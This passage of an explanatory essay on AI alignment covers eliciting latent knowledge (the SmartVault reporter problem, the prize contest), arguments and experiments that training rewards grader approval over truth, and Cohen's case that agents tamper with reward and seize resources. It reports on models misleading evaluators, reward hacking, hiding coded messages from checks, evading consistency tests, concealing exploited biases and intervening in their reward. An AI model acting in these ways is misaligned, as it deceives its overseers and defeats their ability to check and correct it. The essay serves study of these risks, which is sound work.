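However, the honest embedding can reuse parts of the model too. A world model that includes people has to include a lot about how they use language, and according to the essay, this is very plausibly enough to remove the mimicry embedding's advantage. The essay gives two cases where it might not be enough. The model might represent people only as collections of neurons, from which it is hard to extract the meaning of a word. Or it might represent people's use of language together with their mistakes, so that the easiest way to reuse the language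 is to reuse the mistakes as well.

Christiano proposed a way for the honest embedding to offset its added complexity. The developers would leave the human out of the world model, then fill the gap with a human model that makes the honest and mimicked answers agree. The honest embedding would then supply much of the information about language that the human model needs. In one revised version, the answers have to agree only on questions that the human understands. But the gap could then be filled with a human who understands nothing, and the condition would hold automatically. The essay describes this as the "rocks for brains" problem and as basically fatal to that version.

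### When translation is long or slow

Even a reporter that can't reuse anything might learn to simulate people from scratch, because the human's model of the world has a fixed size, while the predictor's can grow without any obvious limit and may become harder to translate from as it does. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the question is how many people are in a room, and the translation gets longer as the predictor's basic terms change from solid objects to molecules, then atoms, then fields.

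They also give a complete example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules depending on their neighbors. The predictor represents the individual cells. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in blocks of 1,000 by 1,000, from which they infer several types of object. One type has five cells and moves diagonally. Suppose someone asks how likely it is that such an object is at a certain place and time. The direct translator adds up the predictor's probabilities for all the histories in which the right pattern of cells is there. The human simulator works out the counts that people would see and applies the people's rules for inferring objects.

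The direct translator must store the exact pattern for each type of object, while the human simulator only needs to store how the objects behave. As objects get larger, the patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells, but the rules of behavior grow more slowly, so for large enough objects the human simulator has the shorter description. It can also be quicker, because the direct translator has to check every cell in the pattern.

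It is not clear how often this happens in language models. Christiano and colleagues consider it possible that some of the computation in large models has no short explanation. For simple facts, though, the evidence suggests otherwise, since the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested are in effect very short translations. But those probes worked on facts that people already know, and the hard cases are facts that people don't know and that the model represents in terms people don't have.

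### Four penalties and their counterexamples

Since the labels can't separate the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues looked for a regularizer, an extra term in training that penalizes some property of the reporter other than its errors:

total = L(r) + λ × penalty(r)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the losses are equal, training should find the reporter with the smaller penalty. The paper tests each idea through a hypothetical game between a "builder," who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker," who describes a situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. The situation must be possible but need not be likely, because the goal is a method that works however models turn out to think. A counterexample therefore shows that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but a penalty that fails in this game might still help in practice.

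The most obvious idea is to penalize complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, including how their concepts affect one another, whereas a direct translator only has to define each concept in the predictor's terms. Developers could increase the difference by training a separate reporter for a single question. The penalty fails in cases like the Game of Life example, because with a large enough predictor, even one definition can be longer than the entire human model.

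A penalty on computation time is meant to favor the direct translator, which can look up what the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the video. But if the predictor's net has 10¹³ variables, even a simple operation on each of them takes a lot of computation, and a person's conclusions may be easy to work out on the questions used in training. Extremely hard inferences, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, would probably be too hard for the direct translator as well. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker than the earlier ones, because a cleverly designed set of questions might give the direct translator a large enough advantage.

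The predictor computes its video last, which suggests penalizing reporters for using "downstream" variables, those computed late in the calculation. Suppose a thief takes the diamond behind a screen and the screen rips an hour later. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has represented the theft. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has determined whether the screen will rip, because that affects what a person would believe.

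The counterexample is a more careful thief, who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the thief controls the camera, the predictor can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe before it determines whether the theft will happen. A reporter could save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. This reporter needs fewer downstream variables than the direct translator and fails to report the theft.

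The fourth penalty relies on a direct translator being specific to one predictor. The translator might detect a diamond by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, a test that would produce gibberish with a different predictor. A human simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way. Developers could therefore add a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with.

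A bad reporter could avoid this penalty by memorizing a description of the intended predictor, checking a few details before each answer and producing nonsense if they don't match. It would then work with only that predictor. The description may be short even if the predictor is enormous. For example, a simulation of physics can track a vast number of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

### Checking correlations across cases

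Each of the human simulator's answers is plausible on its own, but the answers may not fit together. Christiano and colleagues give a numerical example in which a thief will take the diamond unless the vault intervenes. The vault has a 1% chance of stopping the thief and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond only appears safe. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

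Some action sequences have a feature X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory, that helps corrupt the camera. The predictor represents this effect, so given X it puts the probability of tampering at 49%. A person can notice X but doesn't know what it does, and still puts the probability at 1%. Given X, the diamond will look safe in about 50% of the predictor's videos, but a person would expect it to look safe in 2%.

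The human simulator uses the predictor's videos and the person's reasoning. When the diamond looks safe, a person would think that either the vault stopped the thief or something happened to the camera, and would consider the two equally likely. When the diamond is visibly gone, a person would think that neither happened. Averaged over all the cases with X, the human simulator's answers give

P(tampering) = 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25

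P(diamond safe) = 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25

A person would believe that both happened in only about 0.5% of the cases where the diamond looks safe, so

P(both) = 0.50 × 0.005 = 0.0025

If the two events were independent, P(both) would be 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, which is 25 times as high. (Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% for this last probability, because they leave out the multiplication by 0.50. The conclusion is the same.)

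| Given X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.49% | 6.25% |

The human simulator's answers make tampering and a safe diamond strongly anti-correlated, meaning that if one happened, the other almost certainly didn't. The direct translator's answers show no such relationship, because the two events are independent in this example. In a real vault they might be somewhat anti-correlated, for example if the vault could do only one of them. The human simulator would still exaggerate the effect whenever the predictor expected the diamond to look safe more often than a person did. Developers who ran the reporter on many cases with X could measure the anti-correlation and penalize it.

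A bad reporter could get around this check by starting with the human simulator's answers and adjusting them. It would look for sets of properties like this one, work out which correlation the developers would find suspicious, and change its answers to offset that correlation without contradicting the video. In the example, it could report tampering in 29.3% of cases, a safe diamond in 29.3% and both in 8.6%. The correlation disappears because 0.293 × 0.293 = 0.086, and the diamond still looks safe in 50% of cases (29.3 + 29.3 − 8.6). But the answers are far from the correct 49% and 1%.

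To make the adjustment, the bad reporter has to know whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond will look safe. It could run the predictor many times to find out, but that would be slow and might give the direct translator an advantage. A model only slightly better than the human's own could reveal the same errors. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the human's model has size N, the intermediate one 2N and the predictor 10¹²N. If compute is proportional to size, a million runs of the intermediate model take two millionths as much compute as one run of the predictor. The bad reporter could even appear more consistent than the direct translator by adding correlations in the direction opposite to the suspicious one. Christiano and colleagues consider this argument far from conclusive, and think that some other consistency check may favor direct translation.

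### Other wrong reporters

The human simulator is a convenient example, but many other reporters would also fit the training data and fail on hidden tampering. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") argues that the problem is any reporter that reasons for itself instead of using the predictor's knowledge. Such a reporter might reason with concepts that no person uses. It would answer the questions people can answer, because it learned to in training, but fail on harder ones that it never learned to answer.

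A reporter that wrongly answers that the diamond is safe may be reproducing a person's opinion, or it may be unable to detect the theft. In the second case, it could also make mistakes that no annotator would make. To show that a reporter follows human judgment, researchers would have to find that its errors match the ones people make, including on questions where a less able but independent reasoner would err differently.

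A predictor might also learn two separate ways of predicting the world, and its reporter might mix strategies, translating directly from one and simulating people for the other. Whether its answer was true would then depend on how the predictor happened to represent the relevant fact.

### The prize contest and later work

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new training strategies. Its *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win by overcoming all the counterexamples known at the time. The organizers then described a new counterexample for each main family of proposals.

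The largest group of winning proposals would reward the reporter for being useful to another AI. In Krakovna, Varma and Kumar's *ELK contest submission*, the predictor has to ask the reporter questions to make its predictions. A human simulator would pass on only what a person would believe, so the predictor would do badly whenever prediction required more than human understanding. However, the reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words. A penalty on long or unusual answers would make this harder, but the reporter could still send a coded message through claims that nobody can check, such as false statements about the dark side of the moon.

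Another winner proposed that similar situations should get similar answers. Suppose a thief puts up the screen in 1 second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator's answers hardly change, while the human simulator's switch abruptly from "gone" to "safe". But similarity is hard to measure. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting "not" barely changes its internal state but greatly changes the world it describes.

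A third strategy trains a series of reporters for increasingly capable predictors. The simplest predictor might be easy to translate, and each later reporter would need only a small update. This resembles a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest because changing would take more effort. The strategy fails if a predictor acquires an entirely new way of predicting, because the translator then needs a large addition, and simulating people may be easier.

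The contest produced no strategy that survived every counterexample, but it showed that some counterexamples depend on extra pessimistic assumptions. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged this by awarding the prizes. The organizers said most submissions explored approaches they had already considered.

Several entrants proposed having the model learn from increasingly careful evaluators and extrapolate to one who is always right. This idea has since become a training method, but the organizers rejected it at the time, replying that the model might just learn to imitate a somewhat better evaluator. If the developers marked each example with its evaluator's quality, the model would probably learn how labels depend on quality, and could behave badly when asked for labels of a quality that no real evaluator has.

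In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried such labels on language models, citing the direct translator and the human simulator as motivation. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model received a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, and had to judge whether the answer was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned a reward of s, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed, in line with the value of s. After training, the researchers used a prompt that specified an evaluator who could not be swayed at all.

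The model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. That figure is an average over nine training runs, of which six learned to respond strongly to the description and three kept agreeing as the original model did. The test was also easier than the one the contest organizers intended. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it, so the training data included evaluators who rewarded the truth. The experiment shows that a model can extend that pattern to a stricter evaluator, but it doesn't test questions that every evaluator would get wrong.

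In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use no labels and methods meant to generalize from easy questions to hard ones. They built datasets around three realistic difficulties and found that no technique performed reliably well on all of them. Combining several predictors, or combining the two approaches, sometimes helped. They also argue that the datasets in earlier studies may have made these techniques look better than they are.

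Working reporters now exist. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, and used it to uncover hidden instructions, among other things. Their training data pair activations with questions and answers, so the old tie can return for any question whose answer the developers don't know. *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* studies how to discover knowledge that a model has but doesn't state. In a related proof of concept, researchers at MATS, an AI safety research training program, recovered a secret word planted in a model, both by questioning the model and by examining its internal workings. Planted secrets let researchers check a method's answers, but people already understand these secrets, so success with them is weak evidence that a method would work on knowledge that people lack the concepts to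 express.

### A reporting rule and a goal

The SmartVault argument is about reporting rules, which turn the predictor's state into an answer. It shows that a rule based on human judgment can fit perfect labels just as well as one based on the truth, and that under some conditions the human-judgment rule is easier to learn. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* emphasizes the difference between the reporter's structure and its objective. The human simulator may simply reason as a person would, without trying to look good to anyone.

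The essay suggests that, with perfect labels, "figure out the answer" is a simpler objective than "predict what people think", because both require the same reasoning and predicting people adds a step. This is consistent with the argument about rules, because a system with the simpler objective could still reason its way to a person's mistaken conclusion.

A reporter can cause problems even if it has no goal. A human simulator gives undetectable tampering as good a report as real protection. If the vault's search procedure chooses actions that get a good report, it then favors tampering.

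Friedl and colleagues formally define what it would mean for a system to pursue the wrong goal. The system must do as well as possible on the training objective in every training environment. In new environments, it must do as well as possible on some other objective while doing very badly on the original one. So the system has to remain competent in new environments, which a fixed reporting rule may not do.

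Suppose the annotators learn about the transistor attack, and the system has information showing that they did. A reporter with a fixed model of human understanding would still answer "safe" when that attack occurs, and would no longer match the labels. A system with a goal of matching labels would switch to "gone", because the annotators would now write that. The switch alone would not establish an accuracy goal, since a more flexible rule could take the annotators' training into account. It would be better evidence if the system looked up what the annotators know before answering, but only when that information could change whether its answer matches the label.

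## The view that training selects the grader's approval

An answer can persuade a grader who reads it, but it can't change a fixed answer key. A system that aims for approval therefore chooses its answer, wording and supporting argument because it expects the grader to accept them.

Matching labels and winning approval can require different answers even when the same person writes the key and grades the answers. For example, a teacher who knows why Earth has seasons might still pass a fluent but wrong essay when marking in a hurry. The case for approval as the target is that training rewards approval directly, and rewards truth only as far as the grader can recognize it.

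### The training game

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) gives an early and detailed version of the argument. Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that uses human judgments and automatic scores to train a model called Alex on question answering and many other tasks. Alex comes to understand how Magma trains it and what its evaluators believe, which Cotra calls situational awareness. On some questions the evaluators are wrong and Alex knows better, so an honest answer gets less reward than the answer they expect. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would probably have gotten more reward by lying about heliocentrism.

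Cotra concludes that this kind of training pushes a capable model to "play the training game", which means making its behavior look as good as possible to the people in charge and knowingly disregarding what they intended whenever that conflicts with reward. More thoughtful evaluators would make fewer errors, but the model would still have an incentive to exploit the errors that remain. Honesty can at best get as much reward as playing the game, and only if training contains no situation where the model could see that dishonesty would get more.

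Some researchers have suggested to Cotra that honesty might be an especially simple or natural strategy, which training would favor even if it earned somewhat less reward. Cotra finds it "dangerous and brittle" to bet on training that is strong enough to produce a world-changing model but too weak to find a strategy that predictably earns more reward. That is a good reason not to rely on inductive bias for safety. It is a weaker reason to think that training won't select honesty, because that depends on the size of the bias and the number of grading errors, and Cotra's scenario specifies neither.

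*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares a model that plays the training game to an engineer who tries to get good performance reviews rather than make good widgets. The process that assigns reward includes collecting information about what the model did, judging it and storing a number. Carlsmith usually treats these steps together because they match so closely during training, but a model could care about any one of them. Grader approval corresponds to the judging step. The model might value approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, as an engineer might want good reviews to get a raise. Either would count as an accuracy goal in the sense used here.

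Carlsmith stresses that nothing in the structure of training guarantees a goal of this kind. Training makes rewarded actions more likely but leaves open what goals, if any, produce them. Carlsmith still finds it natural to favor goals close to reward, partly because they lead to rewarded behavior. Goals that are easy to separate from reward are easy to correct. If a model is driven by curiosity, for example, developers can put it in situations where following it leads to bad behavior, and penalize that behavior.

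The same procedure doesn't work on a goal of approval, because the grader would have to mark down an answer for being the one it prefers. But where the grader is right, the procedure doesn't correct a goal of truth either. The argument therefore favors approval over truth only to the extent that the grader makes mistakes.

### Scoring a motive by the reward it brings

Mallen and Shlegeris turn this reasoning into a general procedure in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Training strengthens whatever computations inside a model lead to rewarded actions. They therefore assess each candidate motivation by its fitness, which is how much a model's pursuit of that motivation during training would increase the motivation's influence.

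To estimate a motivation's fitness, we draw a causal graph from the model's actions, through their consequences, to the motivation's influence after training. We then find the motivation's goal on the graph and ask whether pursuing it competently would increase that influence. We can often do this without predicting any particular action. In the essay's example, a coding model earns reward for each test its program passes, plus a score from a reward model. A model motivated only to pass the correct tests loses reward whenever a test is wrong or the reward model gives higher scores to something else.

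For a question-answerer with a judge who reads each answer, the main path on the graph is:

answer and explanation → judge's verdict → reward → influence of the motive

The judge's verdict depends on whether the answer is true, but also on the judge's prior beliefs and the quality of the writing. Suppose training has 1,000 questions and the system knows the true answer to all of them. For 940 questions, the judge accepts only the true answer. For 40, the judge shares a misconception with the annotators and accepts only the answer that fits it. For the other 20, an annotator would have written the true answer, but the judge accepts only a false answer with a fluent explanation.

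| Motive | Judge is right (940) | Shared misconception (40) | Judge is swayed (20) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 940 | 0 | 0 | 940 |
| Label match | 940 | 40 | 0 | 980 |
| Approval | 940 | 40 | 20 | 1,000 |

A model that aims for the grader's approval gets the full reward, because the reward depends only on the grader's verdict. If it aims for true answers instead, it gets less than the full reward whenever the grader rejects one.

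The table assumes the system can predict the judge perfectly. A system that aimed for approval but mispredicted the judge on 70 questions would earn 930, less than one that always told the truth. The approval-seeking system could avoid most of this loss by giving the true answer unless it was confident the judge would reject it. The advantage of aiming for approval therefore depends on how well the system can recognize the judge's mistakes, an ability that probably improves as models become more capable.

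### How a less rewarded motive can survive

Mallen and Shlegeris compare the way training selects motivations to Bayesian inference, with fitness as the evidence. The starting probability, which they call an implicit prior, reflects everything else that makes a motivation more or less likely, including habits from pretraining and how simple the motivation is. They therefore don't conclude that the fittest motivation always wins. A goal of truth might start with an advantage because developers describe it to the model and people often write about it.

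Carlsmith doubts that simplicity matters much here. A capable model already has concepts of honesty and of reward, so a goal only needs to point to one of them. If the model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits would be enough to label each one. Selection could also overcome a large initial disadvantage. Carlsmith suggests that a single update might at least halve the remaining candidates, in which case 100 extra updates would offset odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. For a question-answerer, this would work only if each update counted against truth as a general goal, but an update might change only how the model answers one question.

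A common training method shows how a starting probability and a reward trade off, although it concerns answers and not motives. Developers add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy satisfies

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose the original model gives the true answer 99% of the time and a popular falsehood 1% of the time, and the grader gives 1 point to the falsehood and none to the true answer. The trained model then gives the falsehood 2.7% of the time with β = 1 and 60% of the time with β = 0.2.

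Training also can't reward an answer the model never gives. Under DeepSeek's update rule, a question has no effect if all 16 answers to it earn the same reward. If the model gives the approved falsehood with probability p, the chance that none of the 16 contains it is (1 − p)¹⁶, or 85% when p is 1% and 98% when p is 0.1%. If exactly one answer contains it, that answer's advantage is +3.87, which pushes the model strongly toward it. Even when p is 0.1%, the falsehood has about an 80% chance of appearing at least once in 100 passes over the question.

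Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models probably finish training without engaging in some kinds of reward hacking that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. They also consider a case in which graders catch and penalize a model's first, clumsy attempts at a trick. The model may then stop trying and never discover that a subtler version would have worked. For example, a model that learned early that crude flattery loses points might stay honest.

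Developers also choose between models after training, using tests that weren't part of the reward. If those tests check facts carefully, a model that has learned to please hurried graders may never reach users. Cotra would reply that the careful checkers are also graders who make mistakes. That is true, but the check still helps because fewer mistakes mean less pressure away from truth, and a motive to be accurate that formed earlier can survive a little pressure.

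### Answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure how approval-based training, in this case reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affects real people. They used models with about 7 billion parameters. For question-answering, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage averaging 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. One reward model learned from people's judgments of such arguments, and another from general preferences in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses. For programming, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest correctness tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly write simple tests.

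The researchers then recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs they accepted, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

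| Setup | Change in human approval | Evaluation errors, before → after | False positives, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that draws on this experiment, reports a drop of 1.8 points with the general reward model. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

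Before training, the model often argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. Its programs became harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort.

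In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe a serious problem with the question-answering results. They examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage. The question-answering model saw so little of it that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to choose correctly. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

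Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passages. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose, which it had done in the original training. The missing passages therefore explain most of the difference in accuracy, but probably not all of the original result.

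Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique that includes both sides. They argue that hiding the passage from the reward model was realistic, because people with limited time can't check a long article, and they point out that shortening inputs is common in training software. The first point reasonably describes many graders. But the question-answering model was missing most of the passage too, so it usually didn't know the true answer and couldn't have been giving it up to win approval.

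On the causal graph, removing the passage cuts the link between the facts and the verdict. Aiming for truth then earns no more reward than guessing, and training can reward only persuasive writing. The experiment supports the claim that training favors persuasion when graders can't check the facts. It doesn't show that training favors approval over truth when the system knows the truth and the grader can often recognize it. In the one set-up that Chandna and colleagues corrected, accuracy and reward rose together.

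The programming result is more reliable. The software cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. Still, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They didn't repeat either of the human studies.

### Later work on persuasion and flattery

More recent studies confirm that people's verdicts depend on what accompanies an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged answers from an AI that was right half the time. The study measured

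false trust = (wrong answers that people judged correct) / (all answers that people judged correct)

People accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was very high when the explanation only supported the answer, and lowest when it gave the case for and against it. A system that aimed for this kind of approval would therefore have a reason to leave out the case against its answer, even when the answer was true.

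Graders can also learn from feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gave some participants unhelpful hints. With feedback, reliance on these hints fell from 29% to 4%, while reliance on helpful hints stayed about the same. Without feedback, reliance on unhelpful hints showed no such decline. Even without feedback, an assistant that talked with participants was far more persuasive when arguing for true answers than for false ones. Truth therefore has some persuasive advantage of its own, which narrows the gap between aiming for true answers and aiming for the grader's approval.

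Fabricated references are a case where feedback is usually missing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that nobody can tell a sourced answer from one that merely looks sourced without checking, and that the processes that collect human preferences tend to skip this expensive step.

Most of the other evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues on human preference data collected by Anthropic. Evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and training models to satisfy these preferences sometimes made them less truthful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes when preference data make the reward favor such responses and change the model's behavior.

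In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too flattering. Lambert quotes the model's response to a user who said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet". The model called this "incredibly powerful" and encouraged the idea.

### From rewarded approval to a goal of approval

These findings show that training can reward approval and that models then produce more of what graders approve of. Other changes inside a model would have the same effect, so the findings alone do not establish that approval has become the goal.

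The simplest alternative is that the model learns a habit. It may learn to sound confident and cite figures without representing anyone who will judge it, like a dog that has learned only that whining gets it outside. In an example Carlsmith discusses, a model is asked "do you want to help humans?" Evaluators would probably prefer a cheerful yes to a long, uncertain answer, even if the uncertain one were truer. Training would then penalize the truer answer even in a model that had never thought about its graders, and the model could learn to repeat the cheerful one.

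Wen and colleagues' programs passed tests that the evaluators wrote later and the model had never seen. The model may have anticipated the evaluators, but a habit of handling easy cases would also explain the result, so it may not be better evidence of a goal. The training reward already came from simple tests, and a program written to handle simple inputs will pass most simple tests, whoever writes them.

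Training could also change what a model believes without changing its goal. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a well-meaning coding model that loses reward because it doesn't hard-code the answer that a faulty test expects. It might come to believe that the developers wanted the answer hard-coded, rather than learn to want reward. Similarly, a question-answering model that loses reward for a true answer might conclude that its answer was wrong, or that people wanted a simplified one. Its behavior on similar questions would look like approval-seeking, but its answers might change if it were told plainly what the developers wanted.

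Evidence from sycophancy has the same ambiguity. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers. The paper attributes this to training on human approval, and suggests that the model treats the question as a sign that its first answer was wrong. If so, the model may be trying to correct its answer, but from a bad inference.

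A sycophantic model may flatter someone other than its grader. During training, the grader is often a paid evaluator or a reward model, not the user. If evaluators prefer responses that agree with users, a model can learn to agree with users without ever considering the evaluators. A model that aimed for the grader's approval would contradict the user whenever it expected the grader to prefer that. The distinction largely disappears when developers train on ratings from users themselves. Chandna and colleagues say such training has led production systems to mislead people.

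Looking inside the model hasn't settled the question so far. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had detected deliberately planted bad behavior almost perfectly (99.3% AUROC), but it did little better than chance on their own model. That doesn't show the model was unaware of its errors. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* treats such a result as a failure of the probe to transfer between tasks.

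Developers can deliberately give a model a goal directed at graders. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model that exploits known biases in reward models and conceals this. Researchers can use it to test detection methods. Because its developers trained it to behave this way, it is not evidence that ordinary training has the same result.

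The best argument that training selects a general goal of approval, rather than a set of narrow habits, is that the goal works better in new situations. Mallen and Shlegeris expect narrow habits to do badly whenever training introduces a task that none of them fits. A model that works out what the new grader will like and acts on it earns reward immediately, so each unfamiliar task strengthens the general motive. But they also think it highly plausible that training isn't varied enough for this to matter. If developers use only a few kinds of grader, one habit for each could earn nearly all the available reward, perhaps alongside a sincere aim for truth. Changing what a model believes about its grader would help distinguish these cases, because a model that seeks approval would adapt to the new grader's preferences, while a model acting from habit would behave as before.

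## The view that training selects the stored score

A grader's verdict affects a system only once software turns it into a number and uses that number to change the weights. A system might therefore aim at the number, and treat the question, the answer and the grader only as ways of raising it. The best-known argument for this possibility comes from Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They analyze an idealized agent that has to learn from experience what its rewards depend on. Its developers send a large reward to tell it that something in the world is satisfactory. They argue that the agent can never separate this message from what the message is about. It may conclude that the developers were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

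### The box and the camera

In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation), Cohen and Hutter illustrate the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 reporting how good the world is. A camera films the box, and the agent receives the number as its reward. The box is always right, so what follows can't be blamed on developers measuring the wrong thing.

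To choose actions that earn high rewards, the agent needs a hypothesis about where rewards come from. On the distant hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box. On the near hypothesis, it equals the number the camera sees. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after some experience:

P(near | data) / P(distant | data) = [P(near) / P(distant)] × [P(data | near) / P(data | distant)]

As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict every reward equally well. The last ratio is then 1, so the agent's initial odds don't change.

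The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding up a piece of paper with a different number to the camera. If the box shows 0.4, the paper shows 1 and the agent receives a reward of 1, then the distant hypothesis, that reward equals the number on the box, is false. No similar test favors the box over the camera, because the hardware computes the reward from what the camera sees. An even nearer hypothesis, such as "reward equals the number that travels down the wire", could still predict reward better than the near one. Such tests can only move the agent's conclusion closer to its own hardware.

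A question-answering system could form a similar hypothesis for each of the four targets. The earlier sodium question, where faulty software stores 1 for rejected answers, serves the same purpose as the piece of paper. A system that received those scores would have evidence against every hypothesis except the one about the stored score.

Developers might try to teach the agent that such rewards don't count. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a host suggests holding up the paper during training and telling the agent that the reward is wrong. Cohen replies that the developers would need some signal for "wrong", such as a button, and that the near hypothesis can be amended to fit it: reward is what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. The amended hypothesis is more complicated, so enough amendments might make the agent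 dismiss it. Cohen would like people to study whether that could work.

### The six assumptions

The argument depends on six assumptions about very advanced agents. Cohen defends them in the interview and in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

| | Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | Narrow tasks that never require working out what earns reward |
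| 2 | It plans rationally and understands what information is worth | An agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome it finds plausible |
| 3 | It has no large initial bias toward the distant hypothesis | A chess program that has only ever met chessboards |
| 4 | Testing the two hypotheses costs little | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| 5 | If no theoretical argument rules something out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it | An agent sealed in a room with its operator until its task is over |
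| 6 | A sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker one in any contest it is possible to win | Cohen thinks failure very unlikely |

The first four assumptions lead to an agent that tests the hypotheses and then aims at the stored score. The last two support the further conclusion that the agent would take over the world's resources to protect its reward. Someone who doubts that an AI system could overpower humanity can still accept that it would aim at the stored score, provided it has enough access to the reward process to run a test.

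A made-up calculation shows how the third and fourth assumptions work together. Let *p* be the probability that the agent gives to the near hypothesis, *r* its average reward from ordinary work, and *H* the number of future rewards it cares about. Suppose that, if the near hypothesis is right, the agent can take control of the number and get a reward of 1 every time. A test is then worth its cost when

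p × (1 − r) × H > cost of the test

With p = 0.001, r = 0.7 and H = 1,000,000, the expected gain is 300 rewards, so even a test that gives up many rewards is worthwhile. If the agent cares about only five rewards, the gain falls to 0.0015. It is 0.0003 if the agent looks a million rewards ahead but gives the near hypothesis a probability of one in a billion.

Much question-answering training scores each answer separately. A system that cares only about the score for its current answer has little to gain from an experiment unless it can run it and benefit from the result within that answer. The argument therefore applies better to systems that carry out long tasks or plan across many questions.

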